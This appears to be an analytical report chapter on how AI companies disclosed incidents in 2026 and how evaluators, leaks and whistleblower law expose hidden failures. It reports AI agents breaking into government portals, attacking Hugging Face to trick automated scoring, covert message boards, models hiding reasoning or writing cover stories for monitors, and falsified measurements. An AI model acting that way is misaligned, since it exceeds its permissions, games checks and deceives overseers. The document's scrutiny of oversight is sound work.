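On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at its public address for reporting security problems. Agency staff first saw the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

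Albanese complained, correctly, that OpenAI had taken almost three months to tell the government. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the break-in, then knew about it for another 29 days before telling the agency. The public waited 13 more days, a delay for which the government shares responsibility. Government staff worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the break-in before they were ready.

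(On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, had published advice about the Hugging Face break-in. Neither it nor, apparently, OpenAI knew then that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government site in Australia five weeks earlier.)

The 29 days were a clear delay. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and said it had waited so that it could give the government a full account. That was a poor reason not to send a short warning, because other intruders could have used the portal's flaw in the meantime and the agency didn't need the whole story to start fixing it. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

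OpenAI also told the government in a way that made the failure easy to miss. It headed the email as a report of a security vulnerability, and such an inbox receives those all the time. The email did say that an OpenAI model had read files on the server, so the company didn't hide the facts from the agency. But a phone call to the prime minister's office would have been hard to overlook, and OpenAI surely had someone who could make one.

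OpenAI knew of the Medicare break-in when it published its technical report on 26 August and when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but it didn't tell Australia until a week after the launch. This timing also looks suspicious, though no evidence links the delay to either event, and reviewing billions of runs would have kept the security team busy in any case. An internal message linking the timing of the notice to the launch would show that the delay was deliberate.

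Sources disagree on how many Australian sites the agents breached. Smalley and Greig count the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department among the breaches. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the agents had gained unauthorised access only to the Medicare portal and had used the other sites normally.

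A fourth site belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said this case did not meet its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Yet Information Age reported that the same agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Whether a failed attempt deserves a notice is debatable, but it is a problem that OpenAI both set the threshold and held the logs.

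On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had by then notified Australia about a sixth government site. At the same hearing, Anthropic said that it had searched its transcripts and found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems, but nobody outside the company could check this.

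### The US government sites

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, and data from the Census Bureau, in ways the company had not expected. It said it had found no sign that the agents had used accounts or accessed anything private. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that the agencies also said no private data had been exposed.

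The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack on a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found suspicious activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and several states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

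OpenAI and Transluce share the credit for these discoveries. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its findings in its own review, but that Transluce gave the company new details about activity it had already identified. OpenAI may have published on that Friday because its review was ready, because Transluce was about to publish, or because Australia's announcement two days earlier had made further silence risky.

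OpenAI has not said when it first learned of the activity on the US sites, so outsiders can't calculate how long it took to disclose it. The delay should be counted from when the review found the activity, because OpenAI didn't know about it before then. If the review flagged the sites in September, OpenAI disclosed them reasonably fast. If it flagged them in mid-August along with the Medicare portal, this was another delay of about six weeks. The date should be in OpenAI's records, but it isn't in Transluce's data, which comes from traces the agents left on the open web and doesn't show when anyone at OpenAI noticed them.

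## What outside evaluators were allowed to see

Researchers can study traces on the open web without a company's permission. Evaluators invited by a company can also read internal records and question its staff, but the company decides which records and which staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research.

### The review of the Hugging Face break-in

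Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material they read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. The reviewers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the review's scope and terms.

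OpenAI gave the reviewers better material as the review went on. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, the reviewers noted gaps in the material, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

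To check how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is good at detecting large gaps but not small ones. If the agents that wrote 5% of the messages had been missing, the sample would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one of those messages. For a gap of one message in 1,000, the chance would have been below 10%. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so the check couldn't reveal anything missing from both.

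*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says the review ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own report, published the same day, ran to 37. The reviewers counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also corrected the usual account of the motive, finding that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it.

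Forlini noted that OpenAI had left out both the agents' prompt and any real examples of their messages. The reviewers printed some of the messages and described the instructions, which told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The reviewers also quoted the agents' reasoning, although OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts.

But the review is of little help in judging OpenAI's candour, which depends on when its staff noticed the agents and what they did next. The review's scope excluded the agents' activity in May, their takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI had a sensible reason for the review's dates, since it said that an agent first gained administrator access to the internal software service on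 26 June and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Those dates suit a study of how the agents behaved, but they left OpenAI as almost the only source on the warnings its staff had received since May.

The interviews produced one clue about events outside the period. The reviewers mentioned in a footnote that, according to more than one researcher, the models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. Nine days later, other researchers revealed that agents had been using the German wiki as one of these message boards.

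The reviewers also lacked time and tools. They could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either. The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

### What an outsider needs to be a useful witness

If outside testers may not publish a finding, the public learns of it only if someone leaks it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which require them to get written approval before publishing. The contracts treat their own terms as confidential, along with whatever testers discover by using an unreleased model. If a tester finds dangerous behaviour in a model that OpenAI then shelves, the tester may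 therefore need permission to publish for as long as the model stays unreleased.

OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In its account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) supports this, saying that the company's review changed none of its conclusions. But METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

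Even if evaluators can't publish what a company refused to show them, they can at least publish that it refused. Suppose that one company in ten is hiding a failure, that such a company refuses a request for records 80% of the time, and that an honest company refuses 20% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Outsiders who hear of a refusal should then raise their estimate that the company is hiding a failure from 10% to about 31%. If the refusal stays secret, they have no reason to change their estimate.

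Evaluators also need early access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Yet outside testing has concentrated on models nearly ready for release. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch.

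The table compares six kinds of outsider.

| Outsider | What they could examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Agents' transcripts and reasoning; conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | It can't freely publish what employees say |
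| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release and some non-public tools | It could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models before and after release | Access is voluntary |
| OpenAI's paid testers | Early versions, some with fewer safeguards | They need written approval to publish |
| Early-access customers | A model's performance on their own work | They see no logs or internal tests |

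The two government bodies need a company's consent, though not its money. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes their agreements with OpenAI as voluntary. In 2025 the British institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse every week, using non-public tools. The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, and it disclosed them that September.

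Paid testers, often called red-teamers, try to make a model misbehave. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that red-teamers had used versions of GPT-4o for several months before deployment. The complaints about a rushed week of testing concerned a separate exercise, the tests for catastrophic risks, so they don't contradict OpenAI's report. According to the GPT-4o system card, the red-teamers worked from early March until late June 2024, so part of their work came too late to affect the launch in May.

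Early-access customers are a poor source of information about a model's failures, even though they may use it for weeks before launch. They want to know whether it does their work well, and they usually agree to keep quiet about it until the company announces it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, it selected quotations for the announcement from several such customers, including the coding company Windsurf, about how much the model had improved.

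### Unwelcome findings that became public

Despite these limits, evaluators have published findings that a company would probably have preferred to avoid. In May 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it was too willing to scheme and deceive. Anthropic included this advice in the system card for the version it released. A few months later, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 would submit falsified measurements to auditors and break explicit promises, although it deceived less often than o3.

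METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents used inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without the company's permission. According to METR, the companies approved which non-public evidence went into the report but had no editorial control over the report itself. In June METR said that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. When METR counted the cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, so METR treated neither figure as reliable.

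In October, METR also published several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Evaluators have complained publicly about too little time or access. METR said in April 2025 that it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and had probably not seen everything the model could do. Apollo Research received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its launch in February 2026. Apollo noticed that the model often recognised when it was being tested, and declined to give a formal assessment because a useful one would have needed much more work.

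The British institute's test of GPT-5.5 is the most worrying example. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the institute could not properly test the final version. The public learned that the safeguards had failed but had only OpenAI's word that the new ones worked. Transformer added that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute.

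These cases show that companies don't suppress every embarrassing result. But the companies had agreed to let these findings appear, so the cases can't tell us how many results evaluators softened or left out.

### Whether dependence makes evaluators too kind

METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues, who reviewed the Hugging Face incident, wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Their admission makes the report more trustworthy overall, but readers can't tell which decisions were affected.

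Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says payment never depends on the result. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to invite it back, and an organisation that exists to examine unreleased models may value another invitation more than a fee.

Evaluators have a good reason to accept some dependence on companies. Sydney Von Arx and the other researchers who found the German wiki needed nobody's approval to publish, but they couldn't read the agents' reasoning or count how many had taken part in an internal test. An evaluator who offends a company and loses access can't see those things either. Companies also tell trusted evaluators about failures that outsiders may never hear of. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports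 that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR (2026) had said in June that its data on such incidents included some that companies had reported privately.

An evaluator's dependence on the company probably affects the scope and emphasis of its report more than the facts. An evaluator that published a false count of the agents would risk its reputation, since many OpenAI employees could recognise the mistake. Agreeing not to ask what executives knew is much less risky, because the report can disclose that limit and still be accurate. Readers should therefore check which questions an evaluator agreed to leave out before considering how critical its answers are.

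### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model, but doing so may break the company's terms of use. In November 2023 a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind showed that ChatGPT would reveal pieces of its training data, including personal details, when told to repeat a single word forever. The group had warned OpenAI 90 days earlier. Soon after publication, ChatGPT began telling some people who tried the prompt that their request might violate OpenAI's rules.

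A legal safe harbour would protect people who do such research in good faith. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one in 2024 and developed the idea in March 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as respecting other users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. The 2025 paper also called for a standard report form and a centre to pass reports on to every affected company, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

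One objection is that attackers could pose as researchers, and a company can't tell why someone is extracting dangerous instructions. Clear rules help because they let the company judge what the person did. Borderline cases will still cause disputes, like the one between Cathedral and Anthropic.

The proposals have had some success. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models in good faith and publish the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, but Meta refused. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, released a standard promise of safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. In the United States the protection still depends largely on company policy.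 In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of research from a law against bypassing digital locks.

Even a strong safe harbour would not give outsiders a company's usage logs or training runs.

### "Employee-like access" and the contracts that followed

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

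Anthropic announced its arrangement first, on 15 October. It said it had given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, but had kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). By mid-November METR had reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up its development of new models, and this report prompted calls for regulation.

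OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

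Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

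The rules on conversations are stricter than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. OpenAI approves a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be informed before any substantive conversation. The company would therefore know about the conversation before an unlisted employee could report a hidden failure. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system.

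Slack could be more useful than the models to someone investigating concealment. Transcripts show what agents did, but employees' messages are more likely to show who knew about it and when. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to limit access to those messages, which also contain personnel matters, trade secrets and legal advice. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has also presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises signed in September.

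Transluce is the frankest of the four about the gap between its access and an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the two are "not comparable". Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide on any requests for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Its report will describe these conditions using AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of evaluations. METR's staff contributed to the standard (METR (2025)).

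Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these, and METR and Redwood were able to write about it at length in August. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model now, it would give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, but the public would not see them.

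## Researchers who leak, resign or are dismissed

Evaluators who work inside a company get much of their information from its staff. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there during the review of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI dismissed him around 1 October 2026, along with two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Wang helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

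OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or to the break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 8 October the three published their letter warning that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

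Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable for monitors, which he could hardly do without talking to outsiders. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), he says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything and had discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

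Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that IT didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not identified the information, the recipients or the rules it says the three broke. The researchers have not published their messages, so outsiders can't tell whether Korbak told METR something he had no permission to share. METR should have copies of what he sent but may not be free to publish them. Wang's account would be the easiest to check, because her requests to IT and her report to the executive should have left dated records.

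OpenAI says the researchers violated "clear policies", but the researchers say the company was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. Their account is plausible, since OpenAI had never dealt with such an incident before, but it also makes it easier to believe that Korbak broke a new rule without meaning to. If he did, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had punished a breach of procedure, and his colleagues could still reasonably conclude that talking to evaluators had become dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar dispute over what staff could normally share with outsiders.

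The dismissals may have made other employees less willing to speak, but the letter does not accuse OpenAI of hiding a failure, and nothing published so far shows that the dismissals involved concealment. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed its agreement with METR six weeks later. However, under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, evaluators must tell the company before talking in any depth to an employee who is not on an approved list. This is restrictive, but it gives staff the clear rule the three had asked for.

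### General warnings and specific leaks

Employees of AI companies spoke out often in 2026, but they seldom revealed a failure that a company was hiding.

| 2026 | Who spoke | About what | Specific hidden failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | More than 1,100 AI company employees, in an open letter | The need for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately | No |
| 1 September | An unknown source, through The Information | Concerns about monitoring GPT-6 Astra | Possibly |
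| 4 September | Anonymous sources, through Reuters | When OpenAI learned of the German wiki | Yes |
| September | Jacob Coxon, on resigning from Anthropic | Human extinction; irresponsible conduct by Anthropic and OpenAI | None reported |
| By early October | David Robinson, on resigning from OpenAI | A "broken" culture | None reported |
| 8 October | Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Their dismissals and fear among staff | No |
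| 24 November | More than two dozen sources, through Axios | Unreleased models that are hard to control | Only in outline |

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories, roughly a third, worked at OpenAI. Employees can sign such a letter without disclosing anything confidential, which is partly why so many could do so under their own names.

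Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so was well placed to know what they left out. But the criticism reported in the press was about the company's culture, not a particular omission. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) came closest to a mass disclosure. People familiar with debates at the two companies thought some internal models were too dangerous to release, and some of these people wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This would be a type of failure, because a model that did it would be behaving out of control. But the report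 gives no model, date or test result for this claim, and nobody outside the companies could check it.

In their replies to Mills, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

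Most of the accusations in the table that name a particular incident or model came from anonymous people, while those who gave their names mostly spoke in general terms. We would expect this if confidentiality agreements influence what people say. There are exceptions, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who described the GPT-4 test in India under his own name. It is also possible that most of these people knew of no hidden failure and thought the pace of development was the bigger problem. If hundreds of employees had known of a hidden disaster, someone would probably have mentioned it that autumn, when so many were speaking out. The fact that nobody did is much weaker evidence against a failure known to only five people.

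### Why these employees talk

AI researchers risk less than most people when they annoy an employer, because other companies want their skills. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes key employees leaving Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, and returning to OpenAI. This shows that a valued researcher can change companies twice without harm, but not that a company would hire someone whom a competitor had dismissed for leaking. Programme managers and security staff may also have fewer offers than researchers.

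Safety researchers also belong to a community that extends beyond their employer. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research. They and people from several companies had started a joint position paper on monitoring models' reasoning. Someone with this background knows whom to call about a worrying result, and may care more about former colleagues' respect than about the company's. These ties also give an employer a legitimate reason to worry, because a casual conversation between friends can reveal confidential information to a competitor or an evaluator.

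On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Following this advice could make leaks less likely, because the employees who care most about safety are probably the most likely to report a hidden failure. Suppose 100 people know of a hidden failure. Ten of them care a great deal about safety and have a 10% chance each of leaking it, while the other 90 have a 0.5% chance each. The chance of at least one leak is about 78%. If the ten had resigned before the failure and been replaced by people like the other 90, the chance would be about 39%. Those who resign can criticise the company more freely, but only about what they saw before leaving. Bengio's advice may still be right for other reasons, for instance if the work of safety-minded employees makes dangerous models arrive sooner.

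### Contracts, restricted access and leak investigations

Confidentiality agreements cover current and former employees, and companies also control what their researchers publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, left that October after the limits on what he could say in published research had grown tighter.

A company can also reduce the number of people who have anything to leak. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted staff access to information about its algorithms and new products. While it was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI had good security reasons for these restrictions, since a hacker had read its staff forum in 2023. But the restrictions also keep employees from learning about failures in other teams.

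Companies also look for leakers. In February 2025 Meta told The Verge that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of The Information's article about Astra and say they don't know who was. Such denials show that people can come under suspicion merely because they work on the subject of a leak.

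Most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that they could also lose large future payouts.

### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers employed by frontier AI developers if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

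Suppose a safety engineer and a salesperson both see a log in which a model escapes from a test and attacks a power grid. Under California's SB 53, the engineer can send the log to the attorney general, and the company may not punish her or enforce a contract that forbids the report. If the company dismisses her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The salesperson probably does not qualify for these protections and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected legal violations. SB 53 does not protect either of them if they give the log to a journalist.

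It also does not protect employees who talk to a private evaluator such as METR, so Korbak could not have relied on it. Balesni's discussions with board members come closer to being protected, but only if he told them about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The letter makes no such legal claim.

The catastrophic-risk threshold excludes most of the known failures, including the attack in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people, and the agents on the German wiki, which mainly wasted its operator's time. But an employee can also report that a company has broken its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires developers to follow theirs. If OpenAI had assigned Astra a risk tier and withheld the tier in breach of its framework, a safety employee who told the attorney general would have had a much stronger claim to protection than one who warned that the company's culture was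 broken.

Federal law leaves larger gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, even if they tell only a manager. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November, but OpenAI's staff do not have it. The Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors across the industry. It would protect reports of security weaknesses and of failures to respond to a substantial danger to the public, with no threshold of 50 casualties. Congress had not passed it by late January 2026, and there is no sign that it has since. The Information reports that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing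 that trade secrets could get out. Protecting only reports to a short list of recipients who do not compete with the companies, such as the attorney general, largely answers that objection.

European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities did not act on an earlier report or if the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive is of little use to someone who works in San Francisco, where most of the relevant employees are, and it does not cover Google DeepMind's London staff, who come under British law.

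METR notes that the EU's Code of Practice also covers whistleblower protections.

### What company policies promise

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, compares six companies in *AI Companies*. In the comparison, OpenAI is the only one with a public whistleblowing policy, and none publishes figures on how well its system works. The table dates from a July 2025 campaign and is partly out of date, since Anthropic later published a policy on violations of its safety rules. It also rates only openness, so a company could score well by publishing a terrible policy.

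The Future of Life Institute graded companies' whistleblowing policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), giving Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The small differences between the top three mean little, because some of the evidence came from companies' own survey answers. One item, directly relevant to concealment, measures whether a policy protects employees who report that the company has deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed safety results. Anthropic and Google scored 8 on it, and OpenAI scored 0.

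OpenAI has since replaced that policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (27 January 2026) says the document grew from three pages to 13 and calls it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. OpenAI now promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and send an update within 30 days. In cases of alleged retaliation, it also promises to check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the case. It has made safety concerns a separate category and apparently lets any employee raise them anonymously.

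However, AIWI found that the policy doesn't explain how to appeal, provides no separate route for complaints about senior executives, and doesn't establish that its promises against retaliation are legally binding. An employee who suspects the leadership of hiding a failure needs all three.

AIWI warns that internal reporting can be risky, citing research that found over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This figure alone does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally and everyone faces the same risk, 95% of retaliation cases will involve internal reporters. AIWI's interviews with insiders are more worrying, though it does not say how many people it interviewed. Many of them did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and one found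 it uncomfortable even to ask about it.

Companies have a financial reason to encourage internal reporting. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, but managers can repair a failure if they hear about it early.

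### How dependable leaks are

Leaks usually come months after the event. The public learned of the OpenAI forum breach after at least 14 months, the GPT-4 test in India after about 18, OpenAI's decision not to call the Canadian police after about eight, the Google+ flaw after about seven, the rushed tests of GPT-4o after about two, and OpenAI's knowledge of the German wiki after some weeks. The median delay is between seven and eight months. The median for all hidden failures must be longer, because some never leak. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and its successor in September, so a typical leak would concern a model the company had already replaced.

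Failures are also more likely to leak if they anger employees or interest journalists. OpenAI's exit agreements did both, and they still took years to come out. A subtle flaw in a monitoring system could be far more dangerous but is less likely to leak, because it does neither. Leaks can also do harm. Korbak and colleagues say that the article about Astra undermined their attempt to agree limits on models that are hard to monitor. Koch notes that OpenAI's own documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model and its system card on 3 September, two days after the article, so the public probably learned this only slightly earlier because of the leak.

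Outsiders' ability to verify a leak depends mostly on whether it includes evidence they can check. The leak about OpenAI's exit agreements included signed documents, and within days the company had apologised and changed its terms. The claim that OpenAI's lawyers resisted a wider search for rogue agents came from four anonymous people, and the company denied it. More sources do not always help. If two dozen employees heard about an alarming test at the same meeting, interviewing all of them would confirm that the meeting happened, but not that the test was sound.

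Even so, leaks can supply evidence that outsiders cannot get in any other way. Researchers found the German wiki without help from OpenAI's staff and could see from the website what the agents had done. But the allegation that OpenAI already knew came from insiders, and if true, it would mean the company had kept quiet about the failure rather than missed it.

It is too early to measure how much the October dismissals have discouraged such people. Mills's sources spoke to Axios less than eight weeks later, so the dismissals did not silence everyone, but some of those sources worked outside OpenAI. A better test is whether OpenAI employees still pass on specific, checkable facts about failures, and the Axios report contained very few.

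## What incident-reporting laws required in 2026

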